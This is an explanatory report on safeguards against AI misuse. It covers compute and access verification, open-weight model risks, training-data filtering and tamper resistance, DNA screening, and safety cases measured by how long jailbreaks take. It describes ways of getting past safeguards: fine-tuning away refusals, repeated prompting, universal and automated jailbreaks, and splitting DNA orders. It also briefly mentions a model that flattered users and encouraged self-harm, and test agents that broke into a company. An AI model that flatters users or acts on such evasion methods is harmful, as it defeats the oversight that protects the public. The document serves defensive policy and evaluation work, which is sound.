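Microsoft wants closer checks on some purchases, with providers identifying anyone who obtains "frontier-scale" computing power or elevated access to high-risk abilities. The checks would therefore cover programmes like Daybreak Red as well as cloud companies. Microsoft's summary gives no figures for what would trigger a check.

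A seller would have to identify a customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. Otherwise, a buyer could set up 20 companies that each rented 200 chips, and the seller would not know that one buyer controlled all 4,000. At the assumed speed, 4,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 72 days.

After the sale, the provider would keep monitoring for signs that someone had taken over the account, was evading the checks or was engaged in serious misuse.

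Providers would keep records and share some information under legal protection. If one cloud provider turned away a front company, others could learn of it before accepting the same buyer.

The common baseline matters because a customer who fails a check in one country can try a seller in another. But even a worldwide rule would miss small jobs, such as stripping the safety training from a downloadable model, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch thousands of students. Checks on computing power are therefore most useful against people who want to train a powerful model from scratch or run very many copies of one. They would do little against a government with its own data centres.

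Microsoft sells computing power, so it knows the business but also has a financial interest in the rules. A large cloud company can afford the checks more easily than a small competitor can. That is a reason to set a high threshold for requiring them, but not a reason to reject the proposal.

Governments have been slow to require these checks. Sanctions already forbid American companies to serve certain people and businesses, so cloud companies have a reason to check customers' names, but not to ask what they are training. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but the rule had not taken effect by mid-2025. California's legislature passed a similar duty for operators of large computing clusters in 2024 as part of a wider bill, but the governor vetoed it. In its proposal, Microsoft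 still treats the common baseline as something governments have yet to establish. The companies behind Daybreak, Rosalind and Anthropic's programme set their own checks.

### Does verification keep attackers out?

Verification probably works best against casual misuse. A petty criminal who can open an ordinary account with a made-up email address may not want to hand over a government ID. Nobody knows how many people this deters, because they never apply.

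How much restricting access hinders determined attackers depends on more than the application form. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are attackers. The company approves 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers.

- Honest users approved: 9,900 × 0.90 = 8,910
- Attackers approved: 100 × 0.05 = 5

The check keeps out 95 attackers but also turns away 990 honest people. Suppose attackers also take over one in every 1,000 approved accounts each year. That would give them about nine more accounts, which is more than they got by lying on the form. The company would then gain more from better account security than from stricter vetting.

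Attackers do steal and disguise access, as the activist with the stolen Claude keys and the people behind the platform for virologists did. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use a hardware security key, a small device without which a stolen password is useless. Its rule about approved networks similarly protects GPT-6 Cyber.

Neither measure stops an approved employee who rents out access, or an intruder already inside the customer's network. The company has to rely on monitoring to catch them, and on customers to control their own staff.

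Fast approval also carries a risk. AppSec Santa (2026) published a researcher's account of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic's verification programme the same afternoon. That serves honest applicants well, but it leaves little time to check whether someone's work history is genuine. A same-day decision is reasonable for a lower tier, but for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, a proper check would justify a wait of a week or two.

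### Do defenders benefit?

The argument for giving defenders special access is that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The best evidence so far is Glasswing, which found more than 129,000 software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, 33,000 of which Anthropic classed as high-risk. Defenders using public models would have struggled to match that, since Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

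However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. If each of the high-risk flaws took one engineer a day to check and repair, fixing them all would take about 150 years of work. Users would still have to install the updates. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Early access gives defenders an advantage, but a much smaller one if they have no one to make the repairs.

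### Small and foreign researchers

Selection by size and reputation leaves out some people who defend important systems. An independent researcher can't apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI offered that tier to approved individuals as recently as August and may still make exceptions. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its early partners, an attack on the partner could affect 100 million people. This was not a formal requirement, but choosing partners in this way favours large companies. A national power company in a country of five million people could not reach that figure, even though an attack on it could cut off electricity to the whole country.

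Access can also depend on where an organisation is based. At launch, GPT-Rosalind was available only to companies in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. OpenAI has since dropped that limit for companies, but the sponsored plan it introduced for academic laboratories in October is only for US universities. A Kenyan laboratory studying a local outbreak may need the model more than most American laboratories do, but it has to apply as an enterprise or business customer.

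Companies have good reasons for these limits. An organisation with a security department is harder to impersonate than an individual, and an American company can check a business in its own country more easily than one abroad. Giving the wrong person access to a model rated Critical could also do serious harm. These reasons justify checking some applicants more closely, but not excluding a whole group. OpenAI could let an independent researcher qualify for Red if a software maker or a national cybersecurity agency vouched for them and agreed to supervise the work.

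Small defenders can also benefit without direct access. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help such projects. A volunteer who maintains one piece of software may find a scan with suggested repairs more useful than access to a powerful model that comes with a long list of security duties. But a scan doesn't help a researcher whose own project needs the restricted model.

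### Should companies choose?

A company that runs a restricted programme decides which businesses get a powerful tool months before their competitors. Early Glasswing partners included Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A small security firm that is left out may lose customers to one that got in, even if its staff are just as trustworthy.

Safety frameworks give little guidance on who should get access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber days after delaying Astra, The Next Web observed that the company's framework "governs capability" but not "who gets the keys". OpenAI can use the framework to determine that a model needs strong safeguards, but the framework contains no test for whether a particular hospital or researcher should have access. An applicant can't easily dispute a judgment about its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", because nobody outside OpenAI knows how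 to measure that.

Companies could fix part of this themselves by publishing how many applications they receive and approve, broken down by country and organisation size. They could also give rejected applicants a reason and a chance to appeal to someone not involved in the first decision. Some reasons would have to stay vague, since an impostor could learn from a detailed explanation what to change. But a company that published approval rates of 80% for large American applicants and 10% for small foreign ones would at least have to explain the difference.

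Letting a government decide who gets access would make the decision more accountable to that country's voters, but not to anyone else. Anthropic already vets new applicants for its highest tier with the US government, which has intelligence that a private company lacks. But the US government also has foreign policy interests, so a European grid operator could lose access because of a trade dispute unrelated to security. A better arrangement would let governments block applicants on specific security grounds. The company would apply published criteria to everyone else, and an independent panel would hear appeals.

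## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

Identity checks work only while a company controls access to its model. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and most of the safeguards around a hosted service no longer apply. The developer's best chance to prevent misuse comes before release, when it trains the model and decides whether to publish it. After that, prevention depends on people outside the company, such as firms that make DNA to order and engineers who fix software.

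### What a developer gives up

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without filters and can undo its refusal training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning is not always necessary. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in the institute's tests, but that a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

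The developer of an open model can't monitor its users, ban them, or recall the model if it turns out to be bad. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open model in private to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

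The largest open models require expensive hardware and some expertise to run and alter. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the danger from these models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. This is only partly reassuring, because one capable group can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else.

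### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. It gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June, did about as well as closed models that had come out four months earlier. In a longer test, models worked through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real company would be harder to attack. At advertised prices, one run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

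Other measurements give somewhat different figures. In October, the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind on its cyber index (*Open-weight models*). For general ability, it found an average lag of four months in May. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen.

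If open models stayed six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, one would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cyberattacks, in March or April 2027. It may take longer. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. Still, defenders would be unwise to count on much more time.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

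A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total.

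In the strict version of the filter, the researchers removed everything the program flagged. In a looser version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that are related to weapons work but harmless in themselves. They first removed some questions, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the full set. On a harder format, where models never see the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

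Next, the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly weakened the best of these safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

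However, 10,000 steps cost very little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with suitable text to train on could undo the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100 of computing. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues report that the material for their experiment cost over $200,000 to make, though this includes the test questions as well as the documents. Dangerous documents would probably be harder to collect.

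Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant passage well when O'Brien and colleagues included it in the prompt. Someone with the right scientific paper could read it without a model, but a novice may need help understanding it.

Filtering works better for facts than for behaviour. To explain how to grow a virus, a model needs precise information that appears in few documents. It can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost any text. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders learn from much the same material. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why.

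Newer experiments have made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's grasp of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents had a far smaller effect, equivalent to training with one 30th of the computing. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which had been in doubt because a model may need to recognise a topic to refuse it.

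Filtering looks weaker for protein models, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave and which developers often release openly. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models without viral proteins. The largest became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. Its performance on the family that includes influenza barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins cost between $47 and $79 and restored the largest model's general performance on viral sequences. The sequences come from a public database, so an attacker would have little trouble finding them.

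### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also train a model so that later fine-tuning has less effect. One approach, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues found that it complements filtering, because a model with both safeguards could not easily use a dangerous passage that someone pasted into the conversation. But an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage defeated every combination of safeguards they tested.

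In another method, Tampering Attack Resistance, the developer attacks the model during training so that it learns to withstand alteration. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls such methods promising but early-stage. O'Brien and colleagues left Tampering Attack Resistance out of their experiment, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, intervened earlier. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of the removed documents for one reversed step. An ordinary step adjusts a model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, whereas the reversed step made it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed to train each model on before it could predict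 such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filter alone | Token filter alone | Document filter, then unlearning after training | Document filter and reverse steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

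For the largest model, the reverse steps made the attack about 20 times as long, and the advantage grew with size. Performance on general text hardly changed, though the model did become somewhat worse at biology questions. In absolute terms the protection is still tiny. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the longest attack in the table takes

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations,

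or about half a minute on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The model was still worse at medical questions than one with only a document filter, even after a longer attack, so the table probably understates the protection. But nobody has shown that the trend continues up to models hundreds of times larger, and a developer should not yet release a dangerous model on the strength of it.

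Developers could also confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. They could then keep the complete model for verified users and publish the reduced one.

### Deciding whether to publish

Because built-in safeguards are so weak, the decision to publish a model's weights matters more than any of them. A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then to the public as a hosted service, and later as downloadable weights. While the model is still hosted, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards or decide not to release the weights. This won't expose every danger, since a patient attacker can wait for the weights.

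Before the last stage, the developer can estimate the marginal risk, meaning the harm the model would add to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

A new open model's marginal risk has to be measured against tools that attackers can use. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous project with existing open models, and a 3% chance with a new open model whose refusals someone has removed. The best closed model would raise the chance to 6% without its filters, but with them it adds nothing. The new model's marginal risk is then one percentage point per attempt. A developer who compared the new model with the unfiltered closed model would wrongly conclude that the new model added no risk.

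OpenAI made both kinds of comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. Because those two were already public, the result suggests that gpt-oss-120b added little to this particular danger. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A model can therefore be dangerous and still pass a marginal-risk test if equally dangerous models are already public.

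Like the company rules that take competitors' models into account, this reasoning makes sense for a single release, but small increases in risk from many developers can add up. Developers of open models could not later undo their share. Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the open models available at the start of 2026, would show the total increase.

Tse and colleagues, from Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, propose stricter warning levels for open models than for closed ones, since later safeguards can't make up for a mistake. They would also consider who might misuse the model, where people will run it, what it can do and how well society could cope. It is encouraging that Z.AI helped develop this framework, because its GLM models lead open models in cyber ability. The framework will matter only if Z.AI is willing to hold back a model because of it.

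### The case for openness

Open weights let outside researchers check a developer's claims and do safety research that would otherwise be impossible. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to an AI company. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their own language, and no single firm or government can cut off everyone's access.

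Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents from an OpenAI test broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Open models are especially useful to security workers when hosted models keep refusing their legitimate requests.

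Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The other main objection is that a company can't withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas it can keep a model closed and publish it later if it turns out to be safe. Waiting mostly sets back researchers and small businesses, but they can make up much of the lost time.

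The benefits justify releasing most models, including many that criminals will find somewhat useful, but not the first model that could help a novice make a biological weapon or could attack well-defended systems on its own. The developer of such a model should wait until defences outside the company have improved before releasing it.

### What happens to a DNA order

These outside defences work whichever model an attacker uses. In the Misuse Chain, they act after someone acquires dangerous knowledge and before the harm occurs. The Frontier Model Forum lists several for biology, including identity checks by sellers of specialised equipment and oversight of automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. The most developed is screening synthetic DNA. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published genetic sequence would need the physical DNA, and many laboratories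 order theirs from a supplier.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new policy on such orders, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the rules. Under them, an order from a laboratory with a federal life sciences grant will go as follows:

1. The laboratory chooses a certified supplier. It may not use any other.
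2. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
3. Screening software compares every sequence of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with known stretches of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the list and tests the software.
4. If the software flags the order, the screening service reports it to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also reports any concern it can't resolve.
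5. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

Some laboratories print DNA themselves on benchtop machines. The policy requires these machines to reject any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

The largest gap is that the policy covers only people who take federal money, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law for all suppliers. Until then, responsible suppliers must compete with ones that save money by skipping the checks.

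*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports other weaknesses that scientists have pointed out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rule for benchtop machines applies only to new ones, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Esvelt still welcomes the policy, and Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

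AI biological design tools may also let someone produce a protein that works like a known toxin but has a sequence different enough that the software misses it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a possible remedy from Google DeepMind, a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins that doesn't impair their function. It is a proof of concept, and it wouldn't help against a design tool that adds no watermark.

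Imperfect screening can still be useful. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that these catch 90% of dangerous orders. A supplier chosen at random would then have a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of stopping a dangerous order. An attacker who tried three suppliers would have a 1 − 0.72³, or 63%, chance that at least one filled the order, but also a 72% chance of being flagged on the first attempt. Refusals alone would just send the attacker to the next supplier, so the duty to report may be the most valuable part of the new policy.

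Other countries need similar rules, because an attacker can order from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That could work faster than a treaty, but it wouldn't give suppliers that don't sell to the United States a reason to screen.

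### Repairing software before attackers catch up

Cyberattacks require no physical ingredient that could be controlled, so the main defence outside the model is to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. Once an open model is equally capable, attackers can use it to search for the same flaws without a provider monitoring them.

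With a lag of six to seven months, the partners who got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had until October or November to finish repairs. Fixing the 33,000 high-risk flaws that Glasswing had found by July would take about 300 engineers six months, if each engineer fixed one flaw a day. Large software companies can spare that many people, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software can't.

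Fixes can also help attackers if users receive them too late. The developers of an open-source program often publish a fix in its source code before they send out the update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, see what was wrong and attack anyone who still has the old version. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

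Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, or keep security fixes private until the update is ready. Some users still won't be able to install the update quickly. A hospital, for example, may have to test it on its scanners before relying on them again, and until then it is safest to keep those machines off the internet.

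## How can anyone tell whether the safeguards meet the standard?

When a hosted model reaches a capability threshold, its developer has to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough for release. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It published many test results but no estimate of the remaining risk, so outsiders could not tell how close the decision had been.

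Other companies have the same problem. GovAI's 2026 paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, has published one of the most detailed methods so far.

### AISI's five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that a developer work through five steps:

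1. State the requirement. The developer turns a general rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into something the safeguards must achieve. It also names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear.
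3. Gather evidence. This can come from fixed sets of dangerous requests, from automated attacks, or from red teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or check what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular tests after release, because safeguards that hold today may fail against next month's jailbreak.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The developer writes down its reasons, shows them to outside reviewers and, ideally, publishes a version without the sensitive details.

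If the requirement in the first step is vague, even good evidence can't show much about whether the safeguards meet it. OpenAI required Astra's safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or to attack well-defended targets from start to finish. The system card describes three disasters that OpenAI planned for: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. The harm is clearly described, but "robustly" could mean that an attacker needs a day, a month or a year to get past the safeguards, so the same test result could pass under one reading and fail under another.

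The evidence in the third step also has to fit the requirement. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Attack programs had generated the prompts to beat earlier models, so Sol was at a disadvantage. OpenAI also ran the test without the filters that protect the public service, so the results cover only the models' own refusals.

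Even a high refusal rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

OpenAI also runs a harder test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. This test comes closer to measuring how much effort an attack takes, which is what a developer most needs to know.

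### A safety case built on effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes its definition of the term from a British defence standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. If capability tests rule that argument out, the developer needs the second kind, which has to show that its safeguards reduce the danger enough.

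Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of them UK AISI staff, worked through the second kind for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the purpose is to let a developer set a threshold on the measured strength of its safeguards, so that it can make release decisions that others can follow.

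The imaginary developer wants to show that the model, with its safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. The developer considers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer begins by measuring how much effort the safeguards require of an attacker. Experts write a set of dangerous requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Testers then try to get the model to answer them and earn large payments if they succeed. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). For each tester, it plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent.

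Account bans need a separate test. If the developer banned its testers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses, so it tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their hours. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try. This adjustment could easily be wrong. For example, the activist who used stolen API keys could replace a blocked key by switching to the next one.

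In the final step, the developer converts effort into risk. The calculation treats safeguards as a delay:

time needed with safeguards = time needed with an unguarded model + time spent getting past the safeguards

Suppose a novice needs 200 answers from a model and can use five a day. The project takes 40 days with an unguarded model, or 100 days if getting past the safeguards takes another 60. Suppose also that, of every 100 people who start, 50 are willing to spend 40 days on the project but only 10 are willing to spend 100. The safeguards then stop 40 of the 50 people who would have finished with the unguarded model, and the other 10, or 20%, still finish.

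### A worked estimate

To see how a developer could compare such a figure with a limit, suppose people attempt some kind of attack 100 times a year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI, while 0.5% would succeed with a model without safeguards.

- Successes without AI: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year
- Successes with an unguarded model: 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 a year
- Successes added by the unguarded model: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year
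- Successes added if 20% of attempters get past the safeguards: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 a year

The model would add about one successful attack every 12 or 13 years. If the limit is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, the safeguards fail. To pass, the developer must reduce the share of attempters who get past to

0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5%.

Its engineers now have a target. They can improve the filters or tighten the identity checks, then test again.

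The verdict is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Each row of the next table changes one estimate and keeps the others fixed.

| Change to the example | Added successes a year | Result with a limit of 0.05 | Largest share that may get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | Fail | 12.5% |
| 50 attempts a year | 0.04 | Pass | 25% |
| 300 attempts a year | 0.24 | Fail | 4.2% |
| 0.3% succeed with an unguarded model | 0.04 | Pass | 25% |
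| 1.1% succeed with an unguarded model | 0.20 | Fail | 5% |
| 10% get past the safeguards | 0.04 | Pass | 12.5% |

Nobody knows how many people attempt such attacks, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two in either direction would be a modest error. But halving the estimated number of attempts is enough to change the result from a fail to a pass.

The share who get past the safeguards is easier to measure, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If 2 of 20 testers succeed, the estimated share is 10%, low enough to meet the standard. But the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, which would mean between 0.005 and 0.13 added successes a year. Even if none succeeded, the developer would need at least 23 testers to be 95% confident that the share was below 12.5%.

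Clymer and colleagues accept that their estimates would be highly uncertain in practice. Their argument relies at least partly on expert judgment in seven places, including the number of attempts and the choice of test requests. It also assumes that experts have found every way the model could add too much risk. This is a demanding assumption. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

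A developer can allow for uncertainty by choosing pessimistic figures, but their effects multiply. Doubling each of the number of attempts, the model's added chance of success and the share of people who get past the safeguards would multiply the estimated risk by eight. A developer that did this every time would hold back many models that were safe enough, and its staff might stop taking the warnings seriously.

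The calculation is still worth doing because some of its results don't depend on the weakest estimates. If a new filter halves the share of attempters who get past the safeguards, it halves the added risk whether there are 50 attempts a year or 300.

The calculation also shows why the same safeguards may not be enough for every model at a given capability level. Suppose a new model stays within OpenAI's High level but would raise the success rate to 0.9% without safeguards, instead of 0.5%. Unguarded, it would add 0.8 successes a year, and the safeguards could let only 6.25% of attempters through. They would have to be twice as strong even though the model's rating had not changed. GovAI recommends that companies state in advance how their requirements will tighten as a model becomes more helpful within a level.

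### Keeping the estimate current

After a model's release, far more people look for weaknesses in its safeguards, and some share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep its red team working for as long as the model is in use. The red team also searches the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them on the dark web with a budget a novice might have. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

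The choice of one month is arbitrary, but a developer can check whether it is short enough. The paper simulates the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects. In the invented example, someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would need 40 days to finish. A developer that fixed the problem within 30 days would stop that person, though perhaps not someone who had already made progress.

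This reasoning works for biological weapons, which take a long time to make, but not for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack, so a developer that took a month to respond would be far too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. This gap is serious because cyberattacks are the field in which OpenAI rates Astra Critical. For cyberattacks, a developer has to rely more on safeguards that work immediately and on limiting who can use the most dangerous abilities.

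### How long a universal jailbreak takes

UK AISI has measured how much effort it takes to defeat real safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two years of tests in which the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it examined. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) gives further figures. All the reported times are for expert testers.

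| Comparison | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, both attacked for help with biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, attacked for different kinds of help | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

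In the first comparison, testers broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to develop a new attack to break the newer one. That is a large improvement in six months, but it did not extend to every company, and even a well-defended model could be weak outside biology. A company that reports how long testers took to break its safeguards against biological misuse has therefore shown very little about its safeguards against fraud.

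The differences seem to come mainly from how much work companies put into their safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A developer can't assume that its next model will be harder to misuse just because it is more intelligent.

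Davies calls the time a rough metric, and it would be a mistake for a safety case to assume that every attacker needs seven hours. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, and a count of hours leaves out the accounts that a novice might lose along the way. But one expert can also publish a jailbreak for thousands of novices to use.

It is also unclear how much a working jailbreak helps an attacker. The forbidden information that AISI obtained with its universal jailbreaks was about as accurate as what an unguarded model would give. But the attacks that Anthropic's researchers tried on Claude Opus 4 made the model much worse at hard science questions. A good test should therefore measure the quality of the answers as well as the time needed to get them.

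The time human experts need to find a jailbreak is also becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. If a program can find the jailbreaks, the cost of computing matters more than hours of expert work.

Safeguards have also improved. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that four private red-teaming organisations had found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met its criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it obtained help that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

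This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the organisations spent, so their result can't be compared with AISI's times. OpenAI's own search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. For that search, OpenAI had the advantage of access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. The search was also very large. One part alone used computing equivalent to running a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years.

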